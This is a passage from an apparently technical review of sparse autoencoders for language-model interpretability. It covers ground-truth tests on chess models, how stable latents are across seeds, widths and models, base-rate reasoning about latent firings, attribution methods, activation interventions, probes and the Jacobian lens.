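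A dictionary could therefore explain over 90% of such a vector and still miss the part that matters most. It is unknown whether real SAEs miss it. The experiment also used private models, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

### Tests where the answer is known

In ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a dictionary has failed to recover a property or the model never represented it clearly. Board games help because the researcher knows the position of every piece. Karvonen and colleagues trained transformers on written records of chess and Othello games, then trained dictionaries on the models' activations. Shi and colleagues report two scores for chess. *Coverage* measures how well the best single latent detects each property of the board. *Board reconstruction* measures how well groups of very precise latents recover the whole position.

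| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best dictionaries | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Dictionaries for a random transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained transformer | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The probes show that the network represents the board almost perfectly in a linearly readable form, so the gap between 0.48 and 0.98 is a shortcoming of the dictionaries rather than the network. The dictionaries capture much of this information, since they far outscore dictionaries trained on a random network, but they rarely have a separate latent for each board property.

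The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they are trained on labelled examples of each property and SAEs are trained without labels. The higher score for board reconstruction also suggests that much of the information that seems missing is split across several latents. This is a milder problem for analysts than lost information, provided they can find the right latents.

Probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategic chess concepts, and the dictionaries did worst on those same six. In these cases, the network itself may be part of the reason for the dictionaries' poor results. When a layer looks entangled for a concept, researchers should therefore test it with a probe before concluding that the dictionary is the cause.

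High scores need checking too. At layer 1, where probes found little information about the board, a dictionary still scored 0.52 on reconstruction. Most of that score came from pieces that had never moved, and it dropped to 0.01 when the researchers left out pieces on their starting squares.

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial vectors from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally common, two popular designs explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only three of the true directions. In the same setting, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions and a Matryoshka dictionary recovered 0.03%.

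The Matryoshka result is almost the reverse of the one at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where nesting nearly eliminated absorption. Nesting is designed to capture hierarchy, and the random directions had none. How clean a layer looks under a given dictionary therefore depends on how the layer's features are organised. For the middle layers of a language model, nobody yet has a ground truth to check the dictionary against, as the board provides in chess.

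## Which middle-layer findings stay stable when the analysis is repeated

Researchers have no known set of correct features to check a middle-layer dictionary against, so they repeat the analysis. They retrain the dictionary after changing the random seed (which sets the starting weights), the dictionary's width, its L0, the training text or the language model itself, and check which latents reappear. A finding is stable if it still holds after the change.

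Stability differs from causal relevance, which is whether changing a latent changes the model's output. Every training run should produce latents for the huge, nearly constant vector at the first token, although disturbing that vector barely affects later predictions. Deleting a latent that only one run produced can still change the output, because its direction may overlap with directions the model uses.

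### How to tell whether a latent has come back

Latents have no natural order, so latent 700 in one dictionary has nothing to do with latent 700 in another. Researchers usually compare decoder directions by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_j\rVert},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The simplest rule pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but then two latents can claim the same partner.

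One-to-one matching pairs each latent with a different candidate, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with two candidates, and latent B has 0.85 and 0.2. Both are most similar to the first candidate. The best one-to-one matching pairs B with the first candidate and A with the second, for a total of 1.65 instead of 1.1. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds this matching efficiently, and found that its results rarely differed from those of the nearest-neighbour rule.

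The threshold for calling two latents "the same" matters much more. A common choice is a cosine similarity of 0.7, far above the 0.14 or so that is typical for the nearest of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions. But at 0.7, about half of one direction's squared length is still perpendicular to the other (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used 0.7 for GPT-2 small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B after exploring the data, so "match" can have two meanings even within one paper.

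At layer 12 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that count as stable depends heavily on the matching rule. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares a BatchTopK dictionary trained on 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions picked the same partner for 83% of latents, but only 29% also had both encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7. With 5 million tokens instead of 50 million, the figures were 67% and 2%.

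The looser rule can pair latents with quite different meanings. In one weakly aligned pair of ReLU latents, the first responded to the word "average" and statistical expressions, and the second responded to LaTeX code and mathematical formatting. In two of the three published example pairs, the latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be unlikely unless the runs shared their starting weights. If they did, training with a new seed would probably lower the agreement further.

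*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for a threshold near 0.7. A language model rated how similar the descriptions of matched latents were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK dictionaries on the same data in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings paired it with the same latent in the other dictionary, with a similarity of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 42% for dictionaries with 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP of the 12-layer Pythia-160M, and 30% for dictionaries with 131,000 latents on an MLP in the 32-layer Llama 3 8B.

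Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Among nine dictionaries trained on the same Pythia MLP, about 35% of an average dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.87. Its closest match in a second dictionary was a latent for characters inside longer, often non-English words, so an analyst with only that dictionary would have had no latent for the country names.

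Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They measured consistency as the average similarity after one-to-one matching, so this result is compatible with a shared fraction of 42%. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 42% of latents matched at 0.98 and the rest at 0.67.

In this case, though, the dictionaries do seem more consistent, because 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. They had half as many latents as the dictionaries Paulo and Belrose trained for Pythia, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. Song and colleagues also selected the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

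The largest test of whether latents recur across random seeds used a middle layer. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries at layer 7 of the 12-layer GPT-2 small. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries had a match and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and the rest fell in between.

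They then compared layers and widths in three models.

| Model | Layer | Unstable / stable, 16,384 latents | Unstable / stable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (12 layers) | 4 | 22% / 34% | 9% / 39% |
| | 7 | 8% / 45% | 5% / 43% |
| | 10 | 3% / 48% | 4% / 43% |
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 4 | 14% / 42% | 5% / 63% |
| | 7 | 6% / 51% | 47% / 32% |
| | 10 | 6% / 46% | 11% / 46% |
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 7 | 4% / 65% | 2% / 59% |
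| | 12 | 1% / 56% | 2% / 48% |
| | 18 | 1% / 68% | 2% / 51% |

Layer 7 of GPT-2 small appears here with 8% and 45% instead of 10% and 52%, although the settings seem to be the same, so differences of a few points mean little. The middle layers are mostly not the least stable. In GPT-2 small, the early layer is clearly less stable. Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has the smallest share of stable latents in that model, but it also has hardly any unstable ones.

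The exception is layer 7 of Pythia-160M at the larger width, where nearly half the latents were unstable, compared with 10% at 32,768 latents. The other two layers show no similar jump, so the cause seems more likely to be a bad training run at this setting than a property of the layer.

Paulo and Belrose also compared layers and found that overlap between seeds was almost constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. The two studies' results differ for the end of the model, but neither supports the idea that middle layers are unusually unstable.

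### Rare latents and common ones

How often a latent fires affects its stability more than depth does. Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 for latents that fire at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the few that fire more than 26,700 times per million. This makes sense because a rare latent has few training examples, and small errors in it add little to the loss.

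In GPT-2 small, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time and a "phrase" 4% of the time, compared with 11% and 32% for the stable ones. So the latents that fail to reappear are more often for words starting with "Tro" than for phrases like "so as to". That is reassuring for middle layers, where analysts mostly want latents for phrases.

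Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the effects of deleting stable and unstable latents. They deleted four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than makes up for the unstable latents' lower firing rate. Deleting the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. This compares the latents as groups, so a single unstable latent could still be important on the few tokens where it fires.

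When sparse dictionaries were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, a much smaller share of their features was stable across seeds than with the trained model. Seed stability can therefore distinguish trained models from random ones, which autointerpretability scores often can't do.

### Changing the width or L0

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. The seed experiments are evidence against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested whether the list is complete and whether its features can be broken down, using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

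Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding latents to it from a larger one. In one experiment, 657 of the larger dictionary's 1,536 latents had no close match in the smaller dictionary, which had 768. Adding one of these unmatched latents usually improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, so it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Adding a latent that did have a close match usually made reconstruction worse, because the same content was then counted twice.

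One new latent fired on the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Where the latent fired, the smaller dictionary's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error rose much less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents break down further by training a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them for each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into units for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of the units picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

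The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary's directions, so much of what separates Einstein from other famous German scientists may lie in the remaining 45%. It also decomposed the dictionary rather than the model, which could store Einstein as a single unit whose direction happens to lie near "scientist" and "German". The experiment is better evidence that the level of detail depends on the dictionary width the researcher picks, as feature splitting would also suggest, than that GPT-2 builds Einstein out of simpler features.

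Raising L0 made latents less stable across seeds. At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, increasing $K$ from 32 to 80 raised the unstable share from 5% to 12% and reduced the stable share from 62% to 50%. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend in Pythia-160M. This is consistent with the idea that a high L0 allows degenerate solutions. These comparisons measure stability across seeds at each $K$, so they don't show whether a particular latent at $K = 32$ still exists at $K = 80$.

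Parameter decomposition may avoid the need to choose a dictionary width. Shi and colleagues describe it as a family of methods that split a model's trained weights into components, whereas a dictionary splits the model's activations. To test whether the number of components is also arbitrary, researchers can give such a method increasingly large component budgets and count how many it uses. If the count levels off, it probably reflects the model, but if it keeps growing with the budget, it is as arbitrary as a dictionary's width. Even a stable count would not show that two runs had found the same components.

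### Comparing different models

A stricter test is to compare dictionaries for different language models. Their vectors have different lengths and unrelated axes, so cosine similarity can't be used. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, proceeded as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models and pair each latent with the one in the other dictionary whose activations correlate with it most.
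2. Drop pairs that fire mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top five tokens have no keyword in common, and pairs in which several latents share a partner.
3. Test whether the remaining latents have a similar arrangement in the two spaces, allowing for rotation.

They computed their main score for the third step by finding the combinations of axes in the two spaces that correlate most strongly across the pairs. The score was 0.70 between layer 11 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 when they paired latents at random. Agreement was highest between middle layers in both the Gemma and Pythia models. Early layers scored much lower and late layers somewhat lower, while layer 0 showed no significant similarity.

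This is the best evidence that middle layers are unusually stable in some respect, but it covers a minority of latents, since typically only about 20% of pairs passed the filters. Requiring a shared keyword also favours latents tied to particular words, and would tend to remove an abstract latent that fires on different words in each sample. A second measure, which compares the distances between latents, gave only 0.195 for the same two layers, though random pairing gave almost zero.

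Lan and colleagues used the Gemma Scope dictionaries, and Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that these all started from the same seed. The shared seed is unlikely to explain Lan and colleagues' result, because the two models they compared have vectors of different lengths (2,304 and 3,584 numbers), so the same seed wouldn't give their dictionaries the same starting directions. But it could inflate the agreement between neighbouring layers of a single Gemma model.

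### Latents that come back but are not clean

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, say that before anyone uses a dictionary to explain a model, it has to be a set of "atomic interpretable units" that meets five conditions: each latent stands for one concept, no two latents stand for the same concept, the dictionary covers every concept, no latent is dead, and only a few latents fire on any input.

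They argue that the usual averages hide failures of the first two conditions, because every latent counts equally however much it is used. They therefore compute each latent's dominance, its share of the total activation on a given input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}.$$

Across hundreds of dictionaries with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently firing latents accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation, and for over 30% in some dictionaries. The dominant latents were systematically harder to interpret and more often had near-duplicates. In a dictionary of 10,000 latents, ten mixed latents could therefore take up a tenth or more of every explanation even though 99.9% of the latents were clean.

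This complicates the findings about seeds because the latents that fire most often are also the most reproducible, so some of the most reproducible latents may be among the least clean. The dense latents that Sun and colleagues traced to the residual stream itself may partly explain this overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents have better descriptions on average, which can still be true because the latents that fire most often are such a small group.

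Duplicate latents also distort the matching. If one run's dictionary contains two nearly identical latents and the next run's contains only one, the nearest-neighbour rule counts both as recovered, while one-to-one matching leaves one without a close counterpart.

Making a dictionary sparser may not make it divide activations more finely. For GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found that sparser dictionaries had more dominant latents in 17 of 18 combinations of design and width. A lower L0 can reduce the number of active latents by concentrating the activation in a few broad ones.

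### What survives when single latents don't

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents in GPT-2 small lie mostly in a smaller part of the space than stable ones, and that this part was similar from seed to seed. Different runs seem to cover the same region with different directions.

An artificial example shows how repeated runs can find nearly the same plane but different latents within it. The activations were built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 80 spread over the whole space and 20 confined to a single plane. TopK dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also recovered something close to the plane, but latents for the 20 directions in it came back only about a quarter of the time. With 20 directions crowded into two dimensions, many sets of latents fit the data about equally well.

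The evidence for GPT-2 is weaker than the word "subspace" suggests, because the unstable latents effectively span about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. Even a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of a typical vector. An analyst who knows only that an unstable latent lies in this subspace therefore knows very little about its meaning.

Pooling several runs gives a more practical result. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from many dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and did about as well on standard tests. So reproducible latents can describe most of what the layer contains, even though a single ordinary run doesn't select them.

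Another option is to name the properties in advance. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the sentences about John and Mary, a task known as indirect-object identification. The attributes of a prompt could be which name appears twice, which appears once, and which comes first. *SAGE* (2024), a later work on evaluating large SAEs, sets out the recommended recipe. Subtract the average activation, then find a vector $u_{i,v}$ for each value $v$ of each attribute $i$ so that the sums fit the activations as closely as possible:

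$$\min_{u}\; \sum_k \Big\lVert a(p_k) - \bar a - \sum_i u_{i,\,v_i(p_k)} \Big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $a(p_k)$ is the activation for prompt $p_k$, $\bar a$ is the average, and $v_i(p_k)$ is the prompt's value for attribute $i$.

Fitting activations as a sum of one vector per attribute value is ordinary least squares, so it has no bad local optima and the fitted activations are the same every time. The individual vectors are slightly less certain, since adding a constant to every "first name" vector and subtracting it from every "second name" vector leaves the fit unchanged. This shift cancels in the difference between "John" and "Mary" within one attribute, so that difference is stable provided the prompts vary the attributes independently. A linear probe trained with a standard convex loss is similarly insensitive to its starting weights.

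Makelov, Lange and Nanda evaluated SAEs by comparing them with their supervised dictionary. They tested whether the reconstructions are sufficient and necessary for the task, whether changing a few latents can edit one attribute, and whether the descriptions of latents match their effects. In SAEs trained only on this task, they found two faults they call occlusion (one feature hides another) and over-splitting. Both occurred even though researchers already knew which attributes mattered, so a missing latent is poor evidence that the model lacks the property.

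The supervised dictionary is stable, but it can only contain attributes that someone thought of. If the list of attributes is wrong, every run gives the same wrong answer. Causal tests on the model itself, such as Kissane and colleagues' swap of "and" for "alongside", can reveal the error.

### No true units, or poor training?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are a useful way to decompose the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. Song and colleagues reply that much of the inconsistency comes from avoidable choices in design and training.

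In GPT-2 small, the unstable share of latents fell as Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million tokens, but it levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion. Undertraining can't easily explain that remainder. A different design, the ReLU dictionary, had only 0.3% unstable latents, but it explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89% for TopK).

The studies also disagree about which design is more stable. Song and colleagues got their best results from TopK, while the other two studies found ReLU dictionaries more consistent. This may be partly because many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionary almost never fired, and such latents lower an average taken over all latents.

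Instability between runs doesn't show that there are no true units. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained dictionaries with 160 latents. The learned directions matched the true features closely, with an average similarity of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. The dictionaries had twice as many latents as there were features, so the spare latents could settle in different directions in each run.

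A language model with known units is a harder test. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to fire at a time. Each MLP output is therefore exactly a sum of at most eight known vectors. The neurons are also fairly interpretable. Descriptions of them predicted where they fired with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss.

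They then trained an SAE and a transcoder for the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. For each true vector, they measured its similarity to the closest learned vector. The average was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, while random directions would score about 0.24. The transcoder also scored higher in runs with different sparsity settings and SAE designs, with three seeds each.

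So even when the units exist and the SAE has the right width and L0, it can miss most of them. The transcoder does better partly because it also uses the MLP's input, which determines which neurons fire. The result applies to MLP outputs in a tiny model built to be sparse. An ordinary model's residual stream may have no such units, but an unstable SAE would look much the same whether or not the units exist.

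About half the latents at a typical middle layer reappear almost every time the analysis is repeated, which would be surprising if the dictionary were arbitrary. The latents also depend on the dictionary's width, but this seems to reflect how finely one chooses to describe the activations, and better training is unlikely to remove it. A small group of latents stays unstable even after very long training. The most plausible explanation so far is that they lie in a region of activation space with no preferred axes.

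### What each kind of agreement supports

| What stays the same | What an analyst may reasonably infer |
|---|---|
| A latent, across seeds | The activations and the training loss determine it. A bias in the loss, such as absorption, would come back too. |
| A latent, across training texts | It isn't a quirk of one sample of text. |
| A latent, across widths or L0 | The category doesn't depend on one level of detail. |
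| An arrangement of latents, across models | Both models organise these concepts alike, whether or not they use them in the same way. |
| A subspace, but not its latents | The region is real, but the names of single latents in it are provisional. |
| A causal effect, across methods | The model uses this content, whatever the best way to divide it up. |

Four extra training runs, rather than 96 dictionaries, are enough to expose most latents that depend on a lucky random seed. A latent with a 50% chance of reappearing in each new run would appear in all four about 6% of the time, while one with a 95% chance would do so 81% of the time. The same four runs can be used to check every latent in the dictionary.

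## What can be concluded about a single token

Suppose a latent with the description "farming" fires at a middle layer on the word "his" in "The river bank had collapsed, so the farmer moved his". An analyst could draw four different conclusions:

1. The latent fired here.
2. The concept of farming is present in the model's activation here.
3. The word "farmer" caused the latent to fire.
4. The model used the concept, for example to predict "cows".

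From the activation strength alone, we can conclude only that the latent is active on this token. The word "farmer" could activate a latent whose description is wrong, and the model could represent farming at this position without using that representation to predict anything.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| The latent fired | The encoder's output at this token | Another training run may not produce the same latent |
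| The concept is present | How often the latent fires with and without the concept in ordinary text | Mixed latents, absorption, weak activations |
| An input token caused the firing | A change in the latent when that token changes | Attention may have passed the information through several positions |
| The model used the concept | A change in the output when the concept changes inside the model | Overlapping directions, reconstruction error, compensation by later layers |

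Shi and colleagues use a finer scale of six levels, where the weakest claim is that a feature is present in an activation and the strongest is an account of how the network reaches its output. Probes can support only the weaker claims, so for the stronger ones researchers have to change the feature and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Good test scores for a dictionary can't replace this evidence. Korznikov and colleagues, whom they cite, trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values, and these scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common tests.

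### How often a firing latent is right

A fairly accurate latent can still be wrong most of the times it fires if its concept is rare. In a hypothetical example, a concept is present on 0.5% of tokens, and a latent fires on 80% of those tokens and 1% of all the others. In 100,000 tokens, the latent fires correctly on 400 and incorrectly on 995, so it is wrong about 71% of the times it fires.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
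|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 400 | 995 | 1,395 |
| Latent silent | 100 | 98,505 | 98,605 |

Only 400 of the 1,395 firings (about 29%) are correct. A mixed latent could easily have this false-alarm rate, because a second meaning that occurs on 1% of tokens would be enough to produce it.

Tests often hide the problem by including far more examples of the concept than ordinary text does. If half the test tokens contained the concept, 99% of the same latent's firings would be correct. Balanced tests are convenient because a random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain only about five examples, but the analyst then has to recalculate the share of correct firings for the text being studied. In a farming manual where 20% of tokens contain the concept, 95% of the firings would be correct.

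Counting only strong activations can make each one more reliable. Suppose a higher threshold catches 40% of the cases instead of 80% but cuts false alarms from 1% to 0.05%. The latent now fires on about 250 tokens and is correct on 200 of them, or 80%, up from 29%. But it misses 300 of the 500 real cases instead of 100.

### What a silent latent shows

The latent's firing is much stronger evidence that the concept is present than its silence is that the concept is absent. With the original threshold, the latent is 80 times as likely to fire when the concept is present as when it is absent (80% against 1%). It is only about five times as likely to be silent when the concept is absent as when it is present (99% against 20%).

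Suppose an analyst already thinks there is a 50% chance that the concept is present. That chance rises to 99% if the latent fires, but falls only to 17% if it doesn't. On a randomly chosen token, the chance is just 0.1% when the latent doesn't fire, mainly because the concept was unlikely to begin with.

These figures are valid only if the latent misses cases at random, and absorption can make the misses systematic. If the latent for "starts with S" never fires on "short", its failure to fire there is not evidence about the word's spelling. The dictionary may also have no latent for the concept. Before concluding that a concept is absent, an analyst should check that the latent fires on similar tokens where the concept is known to be present, preferably on the same word.

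### Tracing a latent back to input tokens

The farming latent reads only the vector at "his", but attention has already added information from other words to it. Gradients offer a quick way to find out which words mattered. If $f_i$ is the latent's strength, $x$ the activation the dictionary reads and $e_s$ the starting vector of token $s$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial e_s} = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial e_s}.$$

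The first factor comes from the dictionary's encoder and the second from the layers of the language model. A common attribution score multiplies this gradient by the token's vector:

$$A_s = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial e_s} \cdot e_s .$$

This estimates how much strength the latent would lose if the token's vector shrank to zero. The estimate is exact only if the strength depends linearly on that vector. For a silent latent with a ReLU, the gradient is zero, so it can't show why the latent failed to fire.

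Gradient credits can mislead even when the latent is active, as another invented example shows. A latent for riverbanks has a JumpReLU threshold of 4 and a score of 5, with 3 from "river" and 2 from "bank". Removing either word takes the score below 4 and switches the latent off, so both words are equally necessary. But the gradient method assigns them credits of 3 and 2, which suggests that "river" matters more.

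Attention can produce the opposite error. If a text mentions a farmer twice, a head may copy information from both mentions. When the analyst removes one, the head may put more weight on the other, so the latent hardly changes. The gradient would still have attributed the latent's activation to both.

### Whether attributions are stable

Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, tested whether a dictionary makes attributions more stable. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a 22-layer language model, to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. They then compared attributions based on the last layer's ordinary activations with those based on an SAE's latents.

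One of their measures, relative input stability, is how much an attribution changes relative to the change in the input, and lower is better. For a gradient-based method on the Alzheimer's cases, the score was 5.61 without the SAE and 5.63 with it, so the SAE alone made no real difference.

The only large improvement came from adding a second network that learns to generate attributions. This lowered the score to 5.05 on ordinary activations and to 1.62 on SAE latents, so the dictionary did help when combined with that network. Also requiring the attributions to follow similar patterns across patients raised the score again, to 5.44.

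The second network's training loss includes stability, so the gain doesn't show that its attributions are more accurate. A method that returned the same scores for every patient would be perfectly stable but useless. The experiment also tested a final layer, and attributions from a middle layer could behave differently.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, attribute a model's output without using gradients. They run the model once and hold its attention weights and neuron activations at the values from that run. This makes the connections between components linear, so they can divide the credit for the output among attention heads, MLPs and finally input tokens.

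The resulting scores agree fairly well with experiments. In Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the strength of a component's connections predicted the damage from cutting them, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers. The token scores also passed the same perturbation test as methods designed for attribution.

But high credit did not always mean a large causal effect. Chen and colleagues gave the 12-layer GPT-2 small the task of completing sentences about people such as John and Mary, and compared these prompts with matched ones that lacked the task. Components in layer 0 received high credit on both. Without the task, components from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the important inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the frequency for layer 0 components barely changed.

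An analyst can make the same comparison for latents by running the attribution on "the farmer moved his" and on "the driver moved his", and giving little weight to tokens that receive the same credit in both. The farming latent should also weaken when "farmer" becomes "driver". Replacing a word is usually better than deleting it, because deletion shifts the position of every later token.

### Changing the activation at one position

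To find out whether the model uses a latent's direction, the analyst has to change it inside the model and watch the output. The safest way is to keep the reconstruction error. If the dictionary rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$ and leaves out $\varepsilon$, then $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$. Changing latent $i$ from its current strength $f_i(x)$ to a chosen value $c$, and leaving everything else alone, gives

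$$x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction. Setting $c = 0$ deletes the latent. The error $\varepsilon$ is still part of $x'$, so the later layers receive the original activation with a single change.

Suppose the logit for "cows" is 5.0 with the original activation, 4.2 with the dictionary's reconstruction, and 3.9 with the reconstruction after the farming latent is set to zero. The latent accounts for only about 0.3 of the total drop of 1.1, and reconstruction error accounts for the other 0.8. Comparing only the first and last figures would wrongly attribute the whole drop to the latent.

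Overlapping directions can still make the result ambiguous. If the direction for "farming" has a dot product of 0.3 with the direction for "animals", deleting a farming latent with a strength of 5 also lowers the reading for "animals" by 1.5. A fall in "cows" could then come from either concept. Useful controls include moving the activation by the same distance in a random direction, deleting a related latent, and making the same change at another position.

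An intervention at "his" that has no effect is hard to interpret. Later layers sometimes compensate for a deleted latent, as Cho and colleagues found with the LlamaScope dictionaries. Attention may also have copied the information to other positions before the layer where the analyst intervenes, so the model could still use the concept from those copies.

### Reading longer stretches of text

Token-level latents are inconvenient for questions about a whole passage. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson describe turn-averaged SAEs, which are trained on the residual stream averaged over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation. For a turn of 1,000 tokens and an L0 of 100, a turn-averaged SAE gives 100 latent activations to read, compared with 100,000 from an ordinary SAE.

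Token-level and turn-averaged dictionaries were both trained on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The strongest token-level latents are about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent is about incorrect answers in number puzzles.

A language model then judged the two kinds of description. It picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% of the time with token-level ones. But when asked which description of a turn was more complete, it chose the turn-averaged latents 77% of the time. Averaging seems to bring out the general character of a turn but lose some of its details.

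The arithmetic of averaging explains much of this. A concept with a strength of 10 on one token out of 1,000 averages 0.01, while a concept with a strength of 1 on every token averages 1. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, observed both effects when they averaged activations from layer 24 of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Averaging over more tokens made it harder to recover a secret word that was clearest at the start of a turn. It also made it easier to detect that the model had invented a fact, until the average extended beyond the invented passage.

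Dictionaries that take token order into account are a compromise. The method in *Priors in Time* splits a vector into a part that earlier tokens predict and a remainder. If farming appears only in the predicted part at "his", the context had probably established it already. If it appears in the remainder, this position may have added something new, or the prediction may be poor.

Bhalla and colleagues' training method for temporal latents encourages some latents to stay similar on neighbouring tokens, so ten firings in a row from one of these latents are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

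### Linear probes for concepts named in advance

An analyst who already knows which concept to look for may not need a dictionary. A linear probe learns one direction $w$ and an offset $b$ from labelled examples, and classifies the concept as present when $w \cdot x + b$ is above a threshold. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes did better on average than probes that use SAE latents. The results from the chess models are consistent with this.

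Probes also give better evidence that a concept is absent than an inactive latent does, because they are trained on the concept directly. A failed probe is still inconclusive if the model represents the concept nonlinearly or the labels are poor. Probes also have the same problem with rare concepts. If a concept is present in 0.5% of tokens, a probe with an 80% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate would be correct in only 29% of its detections.

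A probe can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the concept. If all the farming examples come from rural novels, the probe may learn to detect rural novels instead of farming. Testing it on farming in other kinds of text, and on rural novels without farming, would reveal this. Even a probe that passes these tests shows only that the information is available in the activation. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

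A dictionary is more useful when nobody knows what to look for. The analyst can use it to find a candidate concept and then train a probe to test that concept.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents a way of reading an activation through its effects on what the model says. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how small changes in the residual stream affect the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

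$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual output step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. The result is a ranked list of words that this activation tends to make the model say, now or later, on average across many contexts. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and works less well in earlier layers.

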